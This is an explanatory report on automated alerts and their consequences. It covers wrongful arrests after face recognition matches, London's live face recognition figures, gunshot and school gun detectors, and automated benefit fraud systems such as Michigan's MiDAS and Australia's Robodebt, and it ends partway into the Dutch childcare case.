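| Person | The match | Evidence against it | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | Possible match to the photo on a fake card | Bank records from Tennessee | 163 days, partly over probation matters |
| Robert Dillon | 93% | Facial scar, home 300 miles away, no sign of his vehicles | One night |
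| Jalil Richardson | 85% | Time cards from his job | 86 days |
| Jason Killinger | 100% | Photo ID in a different name | Several hours in handcuffs |

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car in a supermarket car park and then learned it was stolen. The sheriff's office ran a face search for the seller and got a match to Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, his time cards showed he was at work during the sale. Investigators might have learned this by calling his employer. Instead, they showed a line-up to the buyer and his brother. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

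The same sheriff's office had run the search that led to Dillon. It told a local broadcaster that it was "incorrect to assume" that face recognition had decided Richardson's case, but Reason found that the line-up was the only other technique anyone had identified in that case. The office has declined to comment on Dillon's case because of the lawsuit. Sheriff T.K. Waters had said earlier that if anyone brought him a match as the only grounds for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. An investigator can meet that standard by holding a line-up and still have almost no additional evidence.

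Killinger's match came from a casino's system in Reno, Nevada, not from a police search. In September 2023 the system identified him as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph, but the officer, Richard Jager, suspected that he had an accomplice at the office that issues licences. Jager phoned a supervisor, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish who he was. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened because nothing corroborated the match. The failure is therefore better established in this case than in the others. The casino has settled with Killinger, and a judge has let him add the city to his lawsuit.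 His claim that Reno police made thousands of unlawful arrests in this way remains unproven.

Requiring officers to investigate further might have protected Richardson, because nobody seems to have asked where he was, but it might not have protected Killinger or Dillon. Jager had the contrary evidence and thought of a conspiracy to explain it. O'Connell did order a number-plate search, but according to the ACLU he did not tell the judge what it had shown. The judge should have been able to weigh that result, even though it didn't prove Dillon's innocence, since he could have travelled in another car. Jacksonville Beach's written policy describes face matches as "strictly investigative leads" but doesn't specify what corroboration an officer needs or what to disclose when applying for a warrant.

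### Fifteen known cases

The ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States by July 2026. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put the number at 16 or more. Both figures are minimums, because cases can take years to become public. Maryland police had an Oklahoma woman, Kimberlee Williams, arrested in June 2021, but the press did not report it until April 2026. Some people may never learn that software picked them out. ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler says officers sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of such tools.

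Other cases are hard to classify. Kylese Perryman, a 19-year-old in Minnesota, spent five days in jail in 2021 for robberies he had not committed. His lawyers blamed face recognition, but the county said its pictures had been too unclear for a search. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) reports that the lawyers themselves could not tell whether analysts using the software or a detective had misidentified him.

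Nobody can calculate an error rate from these counts because no national record shows how many arrests followed a face match. Fifteen mistakes would be 1.5% of 1,000 such arrests but only 0.015% of 100,000. The real number of mistakes is also unknown, so the small count does not show that wrongful arrests are rare.

### Why most of the known victims are Black

Most of the people in the known cases are Black, although Killinger is white. The software may be one reason. A 2019 US government study found that some algorithms falsely matched Black faces far more often than white ones, and Minnesota Lawyer cites a difference of up to 100 times. The gap varies greatly between algorithms, so that figure may not apply to the products police use today.

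Other stages could produce the same pattern even if the software worked equally well for everyone. Security cameras often show less detail in dark skin, especially in poor light. If police arrest Black people more often, a collection of arrest photographs contains more Black faces, and so more innocent lookalikes for a Black suspect. People tend to be worse at telling apart faces of another race, which may affect both the officer who reviews a match and the witness who sees the line-up. When the suspect is Black, police may also use face searches more often or demand less evidence before an arrest.

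The known cases can't show how much each stage contributes to wrongful arrests, but they suggest that the software isn't solely responsible. The pictures in Alain Vizcay Osorio's court file show two men with little in common except that both are Black and have facial hair. Their head shapes, haircuts, features and skin tones are different. Even if a poor algorithm produced that match, the detective should have rejected it.

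### A court compares face recognition to a toy

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, where cameras filmed his face clearly. A detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a picture from the video through face recognition and concluded that the man was Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. In his sworn statement, Kilmer wrote that he had found Osorio's photograph using "investigative tools" and that it matched the man in the video. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May after he proved he had been working in Nebraska on the day of the crime.

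Osorio sued Kilmer, who asked the judge, S. Chad Meredith, to reject the claims without hearing evidence. Meredith refused on 6 November 2026. He ruled that the US Constitution does not allow an arrest "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). An arrest requires probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person arrested committed a crime.

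Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* explains that a warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it, unless the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the court and the rest of the application would not have justified an arrest. Apart from the matching photographs, Kilmer's statement gave no reason to think that Osorio had committed the crime it described. Under his department's policy, a face match could not establish probable cause without further investigation, so he had reason to know that the match was not enough. He also did not tell the court that the match came from face recognition.

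Kilmer cited an earlier decision holding that officers do not violate the Constitution merely by failing to verify information. Meredith replied that the information in that case had come from an FBI file and that nobody had accused the officer of misleading the court.

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no earlier court had ruled against relying on face recognition alone. Meredith thought existing rulings against unreliable evidence and misleading statements were enough to clearly establish the right, and that the violation was obvious in any case. He imagined a detective who walks down the street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank. When the ball answers yes, the detective applies for a warrant and writes that he used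 "investigative tools". Meredith wrote that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but that trusting it without question is not very different in principle.

At this stage of a lawsuit, the judge has to assume Osorio's account is true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win immunity if the evidence shows he did more than Osorio alleges. The decision does not bind courts in other states. It may encourage Lipps, whose opponents also claim immunity, but Fargo disputes that Heck relied on the match alone.

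### Detroit's settlement

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face search and a photo line-up, and detained him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city settled his lawsuit and accepted new rules, which a court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up. They also need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

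These rules are more precise than those in Florence or Jacksonville Beach, because under them a line-up explicitly does not count as corroboration. If Jacksonville's officers had followed them, they could not have arrested Dillon or Richardson on the publicly known evidence.

It is harder to tell whether the settlement has prevented wrongful arrests in Detroit. The ACLU lists three from the city, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since the settlement. It lists several later ones from other places, including Phoenix, New York and Orlando. The lack of new cases in Detroit is encouraging, but three cases are too few to establish a trend, a more recent mistake may not be public yet, and Detroit may have used the tool less. The lack of new cases also doesn't show how many offenders escaped because of the stricter rules.

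### What police would lose without face searches

Before the search that led to Dillon, O'Connell had looked through arrest photographs and the local sex offender register without finding a suspect. A correct match might have led police to a man who was approaching children, but he may instead have remained free to do it again.

A murder case in Cleveland, Ohio, shows how a match can lead to stronger evidence. Detectives investigating the death of Blake Story used Clearview AI, which returned eight photographs. Two showed Qeyeon Tolbert, and others showed people with no apparent connection to the case, including a cyclist in Minneapolis. Police got a warrant to search Tolbert's home and found what they say is the murder weapon, according to Boing Boing's *Cleveland cops ruin murder case by using AI to get search warrant* (2025).

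The trial judge excluded the gun. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which cannot justify a search on its own. An appeals court reversed his decision in September 2025, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. If the gun is the murder weapon, it is far better evidence than the match, because it does not depend on what Tolbert looks like. But police had to enter his home to find it, and if the match had been wrong, they would have searched an innocent person's home.

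Police also made mistakes before they had this software. Courts have overturned hundreds of American convictions because of DNA tests, and mistaken witnesses contributed to most of those convictions. A fair assessment would compare arrests after face searches with arrests in similar cases where police relied on witnesses, tips or their own recognition of a suspect. It would count the crimes each method solved as well as the innocent people arrested. No such comparison exists, and the number of useful leads is as uncertain as the number of wrongful arrests.

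Adam Schwartz of EFF considers face recognition too dangerous for police to use, and at least 20 US jurisdictions have banned police from using it. A ban prevents wrongful arrests based on face searches, but police also lose the correct leads. Detroit still lets police use these leads. Some will be false, but they do limited harm if officers check them before arresting anyone. Checking a suspect's work schedule takes far less time than the 86 days Richardson spent in jail. Detroit's approach depends on officers making such checks and telling the judge what they found.

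## What happens when an alert sends officers out at once?

Officers using live face recognition have only seconds to check a match, because the person flagged is walking past them, whereas the Florida detective who had Robert Dillon arrested had months. Yet by the police's own figures, London's system leads to few mistaken stops and no mistaken arrests. A quick response can do more harm when the alert concerns a gun or a stolen car, because officers arrive expecting danger and may draw their weapons before they check anything.

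### One false alert in 315,000 faces

London's Metropolitan Police, or Met, sets up cameras in a public place and posts officers nearby. Facial recognition software compares each passing face with a watchlist of pictures of people the police are looking for. If a comparison scores above the threshold, officers see both pictures and decide whether to approach the person. The software immediately deletes everyone else's facial data. Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe this procedure in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the force's policy.

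Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met scanned 3,147,436 faces. The software issued 2,077 alerts, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. Ten of the alerts were false, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The error rate looks quite different depending on whether those ten are divided by faces or by alerts:

> false alerts per face scanned = 10 ÷ 3,147,436, or about 1 in 315,000
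>
> false alerts per alert = 10 ÷ 2,077, or about 1 in 208

About 99.5% of the alerts were correct, although the software flagged only one passer-by in 1,500. At the 1% false positive rate in the fraud example, the same crowds would have produced more than 31,000 false alerts.

South West Londoner reports that 87.5% of the Met's alerts were false in 2020. Between January and 10 September 2024, the figure was 2.1%, with one false alert for every 33,435 faces. The force raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 that July, which probably explains part of the later improvement.

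In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software at a threshold of 0.6 and found one false alert per 6,000 faces with 10,000 people on the watchlist. At that rate, the Met would have had about 525 false alerts. It had ten, even though its watchlists were longer than the one in the test. The higher threshold can't fully explain the difference, because the Met was already doing much better than the test in early 2024, when it mostly used its old threshold.

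The street figures can't show how many more wanted people the higher threshold let through, because nobody knows which people on the watchlist were in the crowd.

By the Met's account, officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. They arrested none of the ten. Overall, there were about 160 arrests for every mistaken stop. These officers have a great advantage over a detective who gets a name from a database, because the person is standing in front of them and can show identification. The timings come from the police, though, and a short stop can still be frightening. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts for all of 2025, again with no arrests.

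### When the match is right but the stop finds nothing

If each arrest followed a separate alert, about 1,100 correct alerts did not lead to an arrest. In some of these cases, officers stopped registered sex offenders or other people under court orders to check that they were obeying their conditions. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach.

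Such a check can prevent serious harm. In July 2025, the cameras in Lewisham identified a convicted stalker who was under a court order not to hide his internet history. Officers found that he was using a private browser, and he went to prison. But police also stopped 27 offenders in public at the Carnival who were not in breach, and the figures for false alerts and arrests don't include them. Whether the benefit justifies such stops depends on the conditions the offenders were under and on how often police stop the same person.

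An arrest doesn't prove that the person committed an offence. The Met reports more than 2,100 arrests from the start of 2024 to April 2026, and more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. The difference doesn't measure mistaken arrests, because someone arrested for missing a court hearing may already have been charged.

All these results depend on whom the police choose to look for. According to Holgate and Farbey, the Met's watchlists held 15,537 people on average in the eight months to May 2025. A typical deployment found 0.06% of them, or about nine people. The list for a crime hotspot can include suspected thieves, suspected terrorists, people wanted by the courts and people under certain court orders. Liberty Investigates' *Police forces use facial recognition to track children as young as 12* found that children had appeared on police watchlists at least 1,600 times across six forces.

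A watchlist can also be wrong. Suppose a court cancels a man's warrant on Monday, but the police database still lists it on Tuesday, when the cameras recognise him. The software has matched his face correctly, so the alert counts as a success, even though officers have no reason to stop him. A face recognition benchmark would not detect this mistake, and a better algorithm would make police more likely to find him.

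### Eight of the ten were Black

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people in the false alerts were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance between groups was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called the figure disturbing.

The Met's appeal to chance is reasonable only if Black people were a large part of the group at risk of a false alert. Suppose the software treated everyone alike. If Black people made up 30% of those at risk, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people in only about one such year in 600. If they made up half, this would happen in about one year in 18.

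Who gets falsely flagged depends on who walks past the cameras and who is on the watchlist. If a watchlist contains many young Black men, a young Black man in the crowd is more likely to resemble someone on it. A single watchlist photograph can also cause several false alerts, in which case ten false alerts are not ten independent events.

The National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test found no statistically significant difference in error rates between ethnic groups. That is evidence against a large bias in the software, but the burden could still be unequal because of the choice of streets and watchlists. With only ten cases, the long-run share of false alerts involving Black people could be from about 44% to 97%. Outsiders could say more only if the Met published the estimated make-up of its crowds and watchlists. Still, few people were affected, with eight in a year among more than three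 million faces.

### No wanted person in half a million faces

The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, tried live face recognition at some of London's busiest stations in 2026. By June they had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that over the full six months to July, they scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments, and the false alert was still the only one.

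| | Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | British Transport Police, February to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | More than 500,000 |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 | 0 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| Faces per false alert | About 315,000 | More than 500,000 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 0.5% | 100% |

The railway system made no more mistakes per face than the Met's. But all its alerts were wrong, because it never found anyone on the list. At the Met's success rate, scanning half a million faces would have produced about 330 correct alerts.

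The software is probably not the main reason, since police in Western Australia used the same algorithm on more than 900,000 faces and received 209 alerts. The railway watchlist may have been too narrow. Transport for London says the list for a later stage of the trial, in Underground stations, is limited to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault, whereas the Met also looks for people who have missed a court date. Wanted people may also have seen the signs and avoided the cameras, or the cameras may have missed them.

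The system wrongly picked out only one traveller, so the trial did little harm of that kind. But it cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, resources that might have prevented more crime elsewhere. An error rate based on one false alert would be unreliable. Still, the system scanned half a million faces without producing a correct alert, which is good evidence that this watchlist was poorly suited to these stations.

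### How police stopped Shaun Thompson

Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. On 23 February 2024, officers pulled him aside as he was leaving London Bridge station after a shift. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) recounts that they told him he was a wanted man. When he asked what for, they said they were there to find that out.

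Police stopped Thompson because the software had matched him to his brother, who was wanted by a court for breaking his bail conditions. The brother was accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

Because brothers often look alike, comparing the two pictures again would have told the officers little. They needed other evidence of the man's identity. Holgate and Farbey record that the officers doubted he was the person on the list but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to let them take his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

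Accounts of the stop differ. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, officers held him for more than 20 minutes, looked for scars and tattoos, and repeatedly demanded his fingerprints although he had shown them several identity documents. Ball says the stop lasted 30 minutes. According to the judgment, he had a photograph of his passport on his phone, and officers dropped the matter after looking up his brother's police record.

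A reviewer in an office who doubts a match can dismiss it without the person ever knowing, but Thompson, stopped in the street, had to resolve the officers' doubts himself. The Met's current policy, adopted after his stop, forbids officers to arrest, search or detain someone on the basis of an alert alone. It also states a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person once they have compared the pictures. An officer who is unsure is therefore likely to start a conversation, and a person who then refuses to cooperate may look more suspicious.

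### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued the Met in May 2024. The Met then reviewed its rules and issued a new policy that September. It also paid Thompson a settlement, and he withdrew the claim about the stop itself, so the judges never ruled on whether officers had treated him lawfully.

They ruled on the new policy instead and dismissed the case on 21 April 2026. They had to decide whether the policy left individual officers so much freedom that its use became arbitrary. In 2020, the Court of Appeal had found that South Wales Police's rules failed this test because they did not properly settle who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. Holgate and Farbey found that the Met's policy settles both. Police may use the cameras at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important infrastructure,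 or where specific intelligence suggests they will find someone on the list.

The claimants argued that the hotspot rule covers so much of London that it hardly limits the police. A hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local police district. The claimants' expert calculated that hotspots and the routes to them contain 62% of London's roads and paths. The Met's figure was 7.6%, but it counted only the places in hotspots where cameras could stand, as a share of the whole city, including gardens and the Thames. The judges did not find the expert's figure helpful, because the policy also restricts why police may use the cameras and whom they may look for.

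The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) shows that the case left several questions open. The claimants did not ask whether scanning millions of people is proportionate, meaning justified by the results, or claim that the Met had neglected its legal duty to consider racial equality. The judges also declined to speculate about networks of permanent cameras, such as those the Met has tried in Croydon. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also argues that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

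Thompson said after the judgment that he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. Parliament may change the rules before the courts consider them again. In 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police face recognition and a regulator with the power to pause its use, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

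### The camera misread one digit

Number-plate readers work much like live face recognition. A camera reads the plates of passing cars, and software compares them with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Checking an alert should be easy, because an officer only has to read the plate.

Denise Green was driving a burgundy Lexus saloon late one evening in March 2009 when a camera on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 on her plate as a 7. The resulting number belonged to a stolen vehicle. The photograph was too blurred for the officers in the camera car to read, and they could not see her plate directly. They radioed the number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that police were looking for a grey GMC truck with that plate.

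The dispatcher had confirmed only that the number was on the list, not that it was on Green's car. A sergeant, Ja Han Kim, heard the exchange and pulled up behind her at a red light. He could have read the whole plate but did not. He assumed the officers in the camera car had done so, but they had left the final check to whoever made the stop. Several officers then pointed guns at Green, a 47-year-old woman with no criminal record, and made her kneel in handcuffs while they searched her and her car.

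In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court held that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself justify a stop and that a jury should decide whether the officers acted reasonably. The city later paid Green $495,000.

Jason Potts, a police officer in Vallejo, California, reported in 2018 that 37% of the alerts from fixed cameras in a trial of number-plate readers there were misreads. Software may have improved since then, but at that error rate, officers who received 100 alerts and checked each plate before stopping the car could avoid nearly all of the 37 stops that misreads would otherwise cause. Each check would take a few seconds.

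### A gunshot alert gives a place, not a person

Gunshot detectors use microphones around a city to locate loud bangs. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, sends recordings to company employees, who listen and decide within about a minute whether to alert the police. A quick alert can save a life if someone has been shot and nobody has phoned for help.

Officers who respond to gunshot alerts usually find no proof of a shooting. Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them. The New York City comptroller's audit (2024) reviewed 940 alerts from June 2023 and found that officers had confirmed a shooting in 13% of them.

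These percentages understate the system's precision. Someone may fire a gun, drive away and leave no evidence, so some of the unconfirmed alerts were certainly real. The company has reported an accuracy of 97%, but that figure relied on police to report mistakes, and an officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the alert was false. The true figure lies between these percentages and 97%, but neither audit could determine where.

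Even a correct alert does not identify the shooter. Suppose an alert has a 9% chance of leading to evidence of a gun crime, the person who fired is still there, and officers find five people nearby. Each has, on average, less than a 2% chance of being the shooter. By the threshold formula, a small chance may well justify sending a patrol car, because the trip takes few resources and someone could be bleeding, but it does not justify treating each of the five as armed.

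On 25 January 2024, Chicago officers answering a ShotSpotter alert found a boy setting off fireworks outside a house. One officer heard a bang and fired at him, but the shots missed. The noise would have startled an officer on any patrol, but these officers were expecting gunfire because of the alert, so they had a ready explanation for what they heard.

Alerts can also change how police treat people on days without an alert. The Inspector General found that some officers gave the frequency of ShotSpotter alerts in an area as one reason for stopping or frisking someone. If fireworks set off many of those alerts, officers could come to view a neighbourhood with suspicion because microphones were installed there.

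### Police still came after the school cancelled the alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had eaten a bag of crisps and put the empty packet in his pocket. Police cars pulled up, and officers got out with their guns drawn. They made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. Then they showed him the picture they were responding to, in which he was holding the packet.

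The picture came from Omnilert, whose software looks for guns in footage from school security cameras. At least two groups of people had reviewed it. Omnilert said its team had checked the image and passed it to the school system's safety staff within seconds. The safety staff saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert.

The principal had also received the original alert. In a letter to parents, she wrote that the safety department had "quickly reviewed and canceled" it, and that she had contacted the school's police officer. She had apparently missed the cancellation when she made the call. The officer then asked the local police station for support. The police therefore came because of the principal's call about a canceled alert, not because the software or its human reviewers had sent them.

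Omnilert said afterwards that the process had "functioned as intended", and the school superintendent also defended the system. They were right in a narrow sense, because the software had sent the alert for human review and the safety staff had judged it correctly. A measure of only the staff's decisions would count Kenwood as a false alert that review had caught.

A correction has to reach everyone who has acted on the alert. The safety staff sent their cancellation through Omnilert's system, but by the time the patrol cars set out, the principal had passed the warning to the school's officer, who had passed it to the police station. Nobody further down that chain would see a message in Omnilert's system, so somebody would have had to phone them. Only the people who had made the earlier calls knew whom to phone.

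The warning can also seem more certain once it is passed on. The safety staff could judge the picture for themselves. Officers who hear that someone at a school may have a weapon must prepare for the worst, and the message doesn't tell them that the evidence is a single image or that a reviewer has already rejected it. Their caution then makes them more dangerous to an innocent person. If Allen had reached for the packet in his pocket to show it to them, they might have thought he was reaching for a gun.

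A school could wait for its safety staff to review an alert before telling anyone who might call the police, but if the review takes 30 seconds, everyone at the school is exposed to a real gunman for 30 seconds longer. Schools also have reason to fear a detector that raises too few alerts. In January 2025, a student killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, and the school's Omnilert software did not detect his gun because the cameras had no clear view of it.

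Allen said that the police arrived at Kenwood about 20 minutes after he had finished the crisps. By then the safety staff had found the mistake, and a phone call to the police station could have stopped the officers from pointing their guns at him.

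## How does fraud detection take money from innocent people?

The agency or bank that receives a fraud alert often already controls the accused person's money, so it can stop a benefit, take a tax refund or freeze an account without visiting them. In several benefit scandals, officials took such steps based on an alert and left the accused to prove it wrong.

### In Michigan, no reply meant fraud

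In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that processed unemployment claims and searched them for fraud. It compared what claimants told the agency with what their employers reported and flagged any differences. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 cases of fraud, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015).

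An employer's typing error or a claimant's misunderstanding can also cause a difference. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, explains that it is fraud only if the claimant meant to mislead, and that MiDAS could not determine this. The system instead sent claimants a questionnaire, which they had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. If they did not reply in time, the agency's rules treated them as having lied on purpose. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said the false information was unintentional.

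Many people had no reason to expect a questionnaire. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years and sent some questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used, according to another opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped claiming in 2013 and sometimes deleted the agency's emails without reading them. In 2015 the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty for fraud. Fraud depends on intent, but the agency had learned nothing about hers except that she had not replied.

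The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires to her old address. The system issued fraud findings against her between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and the state later took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She acknowledged misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake. In a 2017 settlement during her bankruptcy, she formally admitted fraud and agreed to pay about a fifth of the original bill.

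Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS issued payment demands and intercepted tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors. It noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices months or years before the state took any money. But the state had not established that they meant to deceive anyone.

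### What Michigan found when it checked

The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known result, that 93% were wrong. That figure comes from an early, partial review in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

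The final review covered people who had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for decisions made with and without an investigator.

| How the agency reached the original decision | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
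| Both groups | 62,784 | about 70% |

Investigators were probably more accurate than the computer alone, but we can't tell from the table by how much, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. An error rate of 44% is also very high for a process that involves a person. The court record suggests the rate was high partly because staff used the same decision rules as the software, so an examiner who followed them also had to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. In some cases, an employee opened the file and the computer decided the case within seconds.

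A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the computer's recommendations. Even this review would have made it easier to uphold an alert than to reject it, because the examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the computer. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

By May 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 decisions in which staff had taken part. In 72% of them, it had originally averaged a person's wages over a quarter, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore seem to have worked while claiming. The agency had at first treated a claimant's silence as proof of fraud, but on review it reversed findings based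 on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do.

The reversal of a fraud finding does not prove that the claimant was owed the money. The state said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They would still have had to repay the benefits, but would not have owed a penalty of up to four times that amount.

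By August 2017, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million. A class action ended in 2024 with another $20 million for about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). Many others could not take part. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) explains that the case was open only to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015.

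### Robodebt and the student who had worked in the spring

Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaging on a much larger scale. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the welfare agency divided a person's annual pay, taken from tax records, equally among the 26 fortnights of the year. The agency then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income. If they did not, it demanded the money back.

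In an invented example, Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December. She then becomes a student and receives a benefit from January to June, when she correctly reports no earnings. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What she reported while on benefit | Not on benefit | A$0 |
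| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income she seems to have hidden | None | A$1,000 |

If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight, the agency would calculate that it had overpaid her by A$300 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the calculated debt would be A$3,900, or A$4,290 with a 10% penalty, even though she owes nothing.

Averaging can also hide real under-reporting. If Mia had instead earned the whole A$26,000 while on the benefit and reported only half of it, she would have reported A$1,000 a fortnight. That equals the average, so the software would not have flagged her.

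Deanna Amato's case was very similar to the example. She told the inquiry into the scheme that she had worked full-time for six months and then studied, according to evidence quoted by Austaxpolicy. The agency claimed she owed A$2,754. It sent eight letters to an address where she no longer lived, then took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87, according to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. After she went to court, the agency recalculated the debt at A$1.48, as The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019) reports. The government conceded that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful, and paid her A$92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid.

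The calculation is correct only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. According to Austaxpolicy, among recipients who had any income, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of unemployed people and older students had a stable income over the year. More than 90% of those whose income varied had some fortnights when it differed from their average by over A$100. An organisation could have learned this from its own records before sending any letters.

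Earlier checks had also used averages, but compliance officers examined the file, spoke to the recipient and asked employers for information before deciding whether there was a debt. Robodebt left that work to the recipient, according to inquiry text reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. Victoria Legal Aid says the scheme also often added a 10% penalty on the grounds that the person had not engaged with the system.

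Lawyers had warned officials in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It found that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who examined the scheme in 2017 after public criticism. The agency had paused the scheme that January. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the agency resumed it for more than two years. The Commission cleared four other people. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

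Australia's robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The official inquiry found that the scheme had contributed to suicides. A court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, but people who chose an individual assessment will not start to receive payments until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That brings the total cost of repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion (Reuters' *Australia agrees to record $309m payout*, 2025), which is more than the scheme unlawfully demanded.

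### Full repayment for a small fault

The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score between 0 and 1, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the staff who reviewed a case received no information about why its score was high.

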